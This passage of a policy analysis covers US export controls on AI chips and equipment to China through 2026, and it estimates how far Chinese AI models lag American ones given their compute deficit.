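| Data | Yes, once released | Low | Medium | Medium | Anyone, for web text; companies and governments, for private records | At once for web text, months for commissioned examples |
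| Algorithms | Yes, once known | Low | Medium | Low | Everyone, for published methods; leading developers, for secret ones | As soon as someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them |
| Talent | No, but people can teach | Medium | Low | Medium | The researchers themselves | The years it takes to train graduates |

Compute is relatively easy to detect because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one or more very large buildings. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the largest size class, above 100 megawatts, in 2023. Satellites can spot most of them, though a government could hide one underground, and satellite images don't show which programs are running inside.

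Talent is hard to measure because citation counts poorly predict who will have the next good idea. Democratic governments also have limited control over where people work and what they study.

These ratings are rough. The "medium" rating for data is an average across very different kinds, including web text, which nobody can withhold, and police video, which a government can withhold. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis is biased towards compute because they considered only deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of it.

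### The chokepoints in making a chip

A rival that wants its own supply of AI chips has to replace several specialised industries, and a handful of companies dominate each one.

The first is design. Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips and hires other companies to manufacture them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, it had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

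Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips in the same package. A processor can do trillions of operations a second, but it sits idle when numbers reach it too slowly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

Fabrication is even more concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips (the 10-nanometre generation and below), and Samsung had the rest.

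The narrowest point in the chip supply chain is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Developing them took several decades and billions of dollars. Factories can print fairly fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, but Sastry and colleagues note that making high-end chips without EUV would be much less efficient.

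Concentration makes enforcement easier, since a government needs the cooperation of a few companies instead of thousands of sellers. But TSMC, ASML and two of the three memory makers are based outside the United States. The United States applies its controls to them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC relies on American tools and software, so it may need an American licence to make a chip for a Chinese customer.

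### From Buchanan's argument to the rules of October 2022

In the summer of 2020 Ben Buchanan published *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* in Foreign Affairs. In the opening, which Georgetown's CSET reproduces, he wrote that policymakers gave data and algorithms enormous attention but treated compute as a boring commodity. He thought China was doing well in both data and algorithms, but he called compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

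Buchanan's argument needed evidence that more compute reliably produces better AI. He told ChinaTalk that OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws and the release of GPT-3 that May were enough to convince him and others who were about to join the Biden administration. They joined in 2021 and spent most of two years getting the controls through the government. Buchanan considers some of that delay reasonable because they were proposing to cut off the world's most populous country from an important technology.

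Officials justified the controls partly by citing the chips' use in work on nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Buchanan thinks these uses would have justified the policy even if AI had never become very powerful.

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued export controls that required licences to sell China chips exceeding limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips. The rules also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. This last measure withheld talent, but for chipmaking rather than AI research.

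The controls initially covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and connection speed, so Nvidia could sell Chinese customers versions that computed just as fast but had slower connections. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and adding one for performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its size. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have preferred to use that measure from the start.

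He would also have acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, which BIS didn't restrict until December 2024. The administration could have applied the foreign direct product rule to nearly all equipment sales to China, but chose to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan instead. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. If so, Chinese factories had time to stock up on the machines they would need to make replacements for foreign chips.

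### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for trusted countries. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. Companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

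The US government also changed direction on China more than once that year. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but in July it said it would allow them again. In September it extended its trade restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklists. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that extension from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026.

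The biggest relaxation concerned the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS put this into a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications. Now it considers each one individually if the chip is no faster than the H200's class and the exporter meets these conditions:

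- American customers must not face delays because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The conditions were meant to earn American companies revenue without letting China's computing capacity overtake America's, but few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

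China was restricting imports of AI chips that the United States had begun to allow. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. But about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

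If those 600,000 chips ran together at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under four weeks. Mohri and colleagues give that figure for frontier pretraining. Nobody has shown that so many H200s would run that well as one cluster, but the calculation roughly shows how much compute Beijing was turning away.

A common objection to export controls is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and so speeds up the development of substitutes. James reports that domestic chips had already taken over much of the Chinese market by August. But Beijing, whose stated concern is dependence on American technology, also protects that market by limiting imports, even when Washington is willing to sell. The American controls probably strengthened Beijing's desire for independence, but partly lifting them didn't remove it.

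### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against export controls would have been that the government couldn't enforce them, because Chinese companies would buy chips through subsidiaries and BIS is chronically short of money. He disagreed with that argument and favoured a larger enforcement budget.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an enforcement gap may have let these subsidiaries buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences for 18 months. Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed.

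Renting chips was a larger gap, and BIS had treated it as legal for years. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

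The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that exemption on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such a customer later also needs a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

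Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s.

At 40% of peak speed and using 16-bit numbers, 760 H200s would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 50 years to complete one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit therefore rules out frontier training in any one data centre without a licence.

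The threshold may be less effective against smaller jobs, because it applies to a single data centre or to a group linked to work as a unit. A company that rented 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centres could seemingly stay below it. That would be an awkward way to train a large model but a reasonable way to run experiments or generate synthetic text, which take up most of a leading developer's research compute.

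The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports them. Another change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by manufacturers such as TSMC.

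This last change could encourage Chinese chip designers to switch to domestic suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that they are making deals with such suppliers. Industry insiders told Yicai that supply could suffer in the short term, depending on how strictly the United States enforces the rules and how much domestic factories can produce. Renting mattered to at least one developer. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

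### The rules in December 2026

The main controls on China in early December 2026 are as follows:

| What a seller wants to supply | American rule | Official source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips up to the H200's class, to users in China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions | Rule of January 15, 2026 |
| Faster chips, to users in China | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Earlier policy, which the January rule left in place |
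| Advanced chips, to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Rule of January 15, 2026 |
| Chips for foreign data centres that rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies | Licence, with case-by-case review; existing services have 90 days from November 19 to get one | Rule of November 19, 2026 |
| Equipment for making advanced chips in China | Licence, depending on the equipment and the factory | Section 744.23 of the export regulations, among others |

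The main proposal to tighten the controls targets chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for the more advanced of ASML's DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would target immersion DUV machines and the servicing of those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). A ban on servicing could work faster than a ban on sales because it would affect machines that Chinese factories already own.

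The MATCH Act would also be expensive for ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. This is the strongest example of the objection that controls hurt the exporter, because ASML funds its research from revenue and its technical lead gives the West its leverage.

Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also raised serious concerns, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in emphasising the dispute, but EconoTimes also reports Dutch resistance. The United States doesn't control the narrowest chokepoint in the supply chain by itself, so its leverage depends partly on its allies' cooperation.

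### Attempts to withhold the other inputs

The United States has also restricted data, mainly to prevent espionage, blackmail and surveillance. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts deals that would give China and several other countries bulk sensitive data about Americans. It covers, for example, genetic data on more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. In the order behind the rule, President Biden also mentioned that such data could help rivals improve their AI. But the rule doesn't restrict public web text, which matters far more for training language models.

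Model weights seem like a better target because they contain the results of all the other inputs. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so that a rival barred from buying chips couldn't obtain a finished model instead. The November 2026 rule removed this control, which the government had never enforced.

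The control on exporting trained models would have been difficult to enforce. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as hard to detect and warn that hackers or insiders could steal them. The control's threshold might also have missed many of the models it was meant to protect, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly fell below it.

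Visa policy is the main way to withhold talent. In 2020 President Trump sought to protect American technology and research by barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion strategy. In May 2025 the State Department said it would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. By August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

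The United States keeps a chip out of China by refusing to sell it, but a researcher whom it refuses to admit may well stay and work in China. Most of the leading Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed in the United States. Excluding such researchers could deprive China of some training and contacts, but it would also give China more talent.

The newest restrictions concern model outputs, which a rival can use for distillation. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The concern is partly about American companies' investment and partly about the chip controls. Distillation could make those controls less effective by letting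 Chinese developers draw on American models' abilities, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

So far, most of the defence against distillation has been technical. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any of the Chinese open-model companies over distillation. Anthropic had stopped users from editing conversation history, a technique that can help them extract a model's step-by-step reasoning. It had also separated its older models from its newer ones.

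A developer can only partly prevent others from training on its model's outputs. It can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it earns its money by giving answers to millions of customers, and someone who wants to train a model on those answers can pose as a customer.

### Did the controls make compute decisive?

Export controls may not be evidence that chips matter more to AI progress than other inputs. If Chinese developers say that chips are their main problem, the reason may only be that the United States restricted their supply. The United States may also have targeted chips because they are easy to withhold, even if another input contributed more.

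The timing counts against the strong version of this argument. The scaling laws and GPT-3 appeared more than two years before the controls. Estimates that attribute a large share of past progress to compute are also based largely on models that predate the controls or that American companies built without such restrictions.

Export controls raised the marginal return on compute for Chinese developers. Before October 2022, a Chinese company with enough money could buy the same chips as an American one, so it was limited by its budget and its judgement about what to build. The controls made chips scarce for it at almost any price. Because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, a developer with a tenth of the chips gains ten times as much from one more chip.

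Export controls could make compute the input that most limited Chinese developers only because compute already contributed a great deal to AI progress and was hard to replace. Restricting web text would not have had this effect, because Chinese developers could have downloaded it anyway.

Restricting access to compute mostly delays developers. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer limited to a fifth of the frontier's compute is one year behind on that measure, and a developer limited to a tenth is about 1.4 years behind. Better methods shorten the delay, and domestic chips could eventually end it. Buchanan, who helped create the policy, similarly argues that a lead in compute only gives the United States time, and that the country gets no credit for the lead if it wastes that time.

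## How Chinese developers fared with less computing power

Since 2022, Chinese developers have had far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, but they could download the same web text and read the same published research. Their progress is therefore the best available test of how well other inputs can replace compute. If other inputs replace it poorly, Chinese models should trail American ones by about as much as the chip shortage predicts. A much shorter lag would mean that something else had made up the difference.

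### The size of the compute gap

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a cooling tower and signs of spinning fans suggested that most of the site was already running.

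Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales at the time to estimate which chips filled the buildings. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The central figure is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

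Comparing the largest sites could understate China's compute if China spreads its chips more thinly, but production figures avoid that problem. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and that Huawei's best chip that year is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia roughly 25 times as much new compute as Huawei.

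Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so the gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the five largest developers on each side in late 2026 and put the ratio at about 10 to 1.

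The future ratio of US to Chinese compute gains depends heavily on US export policy. In an earlier analysis, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed exports of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newest chips, the ratio would fall below 4.

Counting chips by country misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad. A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts towards Malaysia's total even if a Beijing company trains models on it. The amount of rented compute is uncertain, but at least one leading developer, Moonshot, relies on it.

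### How far behind the models are

Analysts usually measure the lag by asking how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is today. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

The most careful government estimate is close to that average. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together.

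DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which use unpublished questions. On a university mathematics contest, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. But when CAISI asked models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

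Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and it did so well on several public rankings that some observers thought China had closed the gap with American models. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), is typical. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compared K3 with earlier American models on two scales. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to coding and office-style tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adjusts for the difficulty of each test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a narrower skill, cyber, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

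| Source | Models | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests in five fields | 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
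| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compares downloadable models with the best closed ones on 17 tests and reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Kimi K3's standing also depended on the test. It led all American models at designing web pages, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models at cybersecurity. In one exercise, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

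The smallest published gaps between American and Chinese models are the least meaningful. The Next Web (2026) reported in April, citing Stanford's AI Index, that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure in October. The 2.7% seems to come from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7% of the lower rating. But these ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference between them has no clear meaning. On the usual scale for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

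A lag of four to eight months fits the better evidence. The lower figures in 2026 don't necessarily mean that Chinese models have become closer in ability to American ones. In December 2025 the best American model in Epoch AI's data had an ECI of 154.0 and the best Chinese model had 145.3, a level American models had reached about eight months earlier. Since January the gap between the best closed and open-weight models has averaged 8 points, close to December's 8.7, but it corresponds to only four months. The lag seems to have shortened mostly because frontier models are now improving about twice as fast.

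Chinese developers may also need more than four to eight months to reach today's American level. Extending current trends, scaling01 estimated that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, in March 2027, 11 months later. American companies have released stronger models since Kimi K3, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported at the end of November that the lag could grow to nine months.

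### Converting a compute deficit into months

A simple formula gives the lag that a shortage of compute should produce:

lag in months = 12 × ln(deficit) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If frontier compute grows 5-fold a year and software improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A Chinese developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute and equally good methods would then have a tenth of its effective compute. American developers would have been at that level about ten months earlier (ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years).

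The result depends on how fast software improves, and estimates of that range widely:

| Yearly software gain | Growth in effective compute | Lag with a 7-fold deficit | Lag with a 10-fold deficit | Lag with a 25-fold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 10 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3× | 15× | 9 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 6× | 30× | 7 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 10× | 50× | 6 months | 7 months | 10 months |
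| 50× | 250× | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |

The formula assumes that both sides have the same software, so faster software progress shortens the lag. When methods improve quickly, a Chinese developer using current methods can match a year-old American model with little compute. If Chinese methods are six months behind and software improves 3-fold a year, the lag grows from ten months to almost 13.

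If software progress is threefold a year, the measured lag is shorter than a tenfold compute deficit would predict. A six-month lag would correspond to a fourfold deficit in effective compute, so Chinese developers would have made up the rest of the gap with a 2.6-fold gain from another source. If software progress is tenfold a year, a tenfold deficit predicts a seven-month lag, which is well within the measured range, so the deficit alone could account for the lag. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers are unusually efficient.

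The short lag is also weak evidence that compute matters little. Under any of these assumptions, a developer with a tenth of the chips stays less than about a year behind because AI is progressing so fast. If progress slowed, the same chip deficit would mean a longer lag.

### Total compute and training compute

The formula needs the deficit in compute that goes into models, while most estimates of the national gap count every chip. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how different the two can be:

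| Model | Developer's country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
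| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 used about 120 times as much. The size of the deficit therefore depends on which American model represents the frontier, and Grok 4 used the most compute but wasn't the most capable. With threefold software progress, a 16-fold deficit would predict a lag of 12 months. Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind, judging by its score, which falls between those of two American models from March and April 2025.

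DeepSeek's training compute has also grown more slowly than the frontier's. Magic, an American company, matched V4 Pro's base model with a fiftieth of the compute, using about half as much as GPT-3's training. This implies that V4 Pro took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 sixteen months earlier. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased more than eightfold over that time.

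Chinese companies may devote a larger or smaller share of their compute to training than American companies do. American companies have far more paying users to serve. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could in principle use a larger share of their chips for research. But Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could use a great deal of compute for research on its next models.

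The chips available to Chinese developers are also not fully interchangeable, so a developer might have plenty of one kind and be short of another, which a national total would not show. Officials have reportedly told developers to use domestic chips to answer users' questions, while considering access to Nvidia's H200 for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

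### How DeepSeek economised

DeepSeek has described its methods in unusual detail. Its December 2024 technical report covers V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken about 18 times as much computation. The real reduction is smaller, because a model that uses all its parameters for every token could perform as well with fewer than 671 billion.

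The company also got more out of each chip. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, chips with slow connections that the first export controls allowed. In direct response to the controls, its engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while computing, which hid much of the delay.

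The final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took it for the full cost of developing V3.

DeepSeek also saved computation after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers often train a second network to estimate how well each attempt is going. DeepSeek dropped that network and instead compared each attempt's score with the average for other attempts at the same problem. V3.2, from December 2025, reduced the computation needed for long passages by comparing each token with about 2,000 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, also compresses its record of earlier tokens. By DeepSeek's figures, it needs about a quarter of V3.2's computation for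 each new token in a million-token passage.

These methods made V4 Pro cheap to use, though its cost advantage is much smaller than talk of a revolution in efficiency would suggest. CAISI compared it on seven tests with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro cost less on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Moonshot took a different approach, building Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. K3 is among the best models at writing the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, which could help its developers get more out of scarce hardware. But according to scaling01, it still needs more tokens than American models to reason through a problem. Using more compute for each answer can therefore offset some of the compute a developer saves in training.

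### What Chinese developers say limits them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training methods and the other half to less efficient use of data. He gave this estimate before DeepSeek released its V3 model, but it contradicts the idea that a chip shortage automatically produces better algorithms.

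In its later report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading American models because its training run was smaller. The company planned to fix this by using more pretraining compute.

Lin Junyang also called the scale of computing the most significant disadvantage, saying that American developers had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He was speaking at a conference covered in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers there put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%.

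Chinese developers consistently complain of a shortage of chips, and the complaint fits their research priorities, although they have an interest in making it because it excuses weaker models and supports their case for more chips or subsidies. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack large-scale compute and capital.

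Chinese developers also had less capital, which export controls didn't cause. A company with a tenth of its rivals' revenue would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. The lack of capital may have limited Liang's company less than others, since it grew out of a successful hedge fund.

### Algorithms, talent, distillation and leaks

If compute doesn't fully explain the lag, efficient algorithms are one possible reason. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which were released within two weeks of each other in 2025 and used nearly the same training compute. The Chinese model scored 5.6 points higher on the ECI. Their uncertainty ranges (90% or similar) overlap slightly, and gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best effort, but the comparison suggests that Chinese developers' methods are at least competitive at that scale.

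Published methods can't easily create a lasting advantage, because American developers read DeepSeek's reports too. Magic's 50-fold saving shows that V4 Pro's recipe was far from the best possible. Chinese efficiency probably did more to keep China from falling further behind than to give it better methods than America's.

Talent contributes through those methods, so it isn't a separate explanation. DeepSeek's staff had to understand the hardware very well to work around slow connections, and most of its authors had trained entirely in China. But talent alone is not enough. As scaling01 notes, Europe has money and talent but has not seriously competed so far.

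Distillation is harder to assess. Besides the American security agencies' accusations in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation. A model trained on another model's answers in some fields could well be weaker in others. But a model tuned for popular tests would show the same pattern, so uneven scores are not enough to tell the two apart.

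Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025, according to scaling01, who considers distillation (training on the outputs of American models) one possible reason. The other possible reasons are that catching up is easier than leading, that the index rewards skills that are easy to train for, and that the comparison selects the fastest-growing Chinese companies. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that analysts don't regard distillation as the only explanation.

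Ivanov found that about half of open-weight models' improvement came from outside pretraining. If distillation mostly affects post-training, it can explain at most roughly half of the improvement, and reinforcement learning and better practice tasks account for part of that half. This limit would be too low if developers also used American models to write much of their pretraining text.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and practice tasks bought from American suppliers. They argue that distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and American companies could do something about it. The distinction matters most if American developers slow down, because efficient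 methods would let Chinese developers keep advancing, while distillation would bring them only about as far as the models they could copy.

Unlike the other explanations, leaks in the export controls reduce the compute deficit itself. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Without those chips, China's compute deficit would have been 1.5 times as large. By the lag formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would add just under two months to China's lag. The low estimate would add about one month, and the high estimate about three and a half.

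Smuggling helped, but China would have stayed close to the frontier without it. The effect on a single company could be much greater, since smuggled and rented chips are often the newest and the best for training. Legally purchased chips also mattered, including the H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The free flow of methods is probably the main reason that Chinese developers could build models far better than GPT-4 with a fraction of its training compute. Distillation may well explain some of the rest of their rapid progress, especially on public tests, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

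### State and consumer data

None of the estimates of the lag credits state or consumer data with narrowing it, and scaling01 lists data among the American advantages.

The ranking of Chinese companies also counts against the old argument that consumer data gives China an advantage in AI. If consumer records were decisive, the companies that run the country's largest shopping, payment and social media services should be well ahead. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, had the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. But the most capable Chinese model in CAISI's tests that spring came from DeepSeek, which began as an offshoot of a hedge fund. In July it was overtaken by Kimi K3 from Moonshot, a start-up founded in 2023. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had consumer records comparable to ByteDance's or Alibaba's.

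In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) credits the open ecosystem around free, downloadable models with helping Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite limited compute. Luong describes how these models attract users, whose work leads to improvements and then to more users. Developers had published over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

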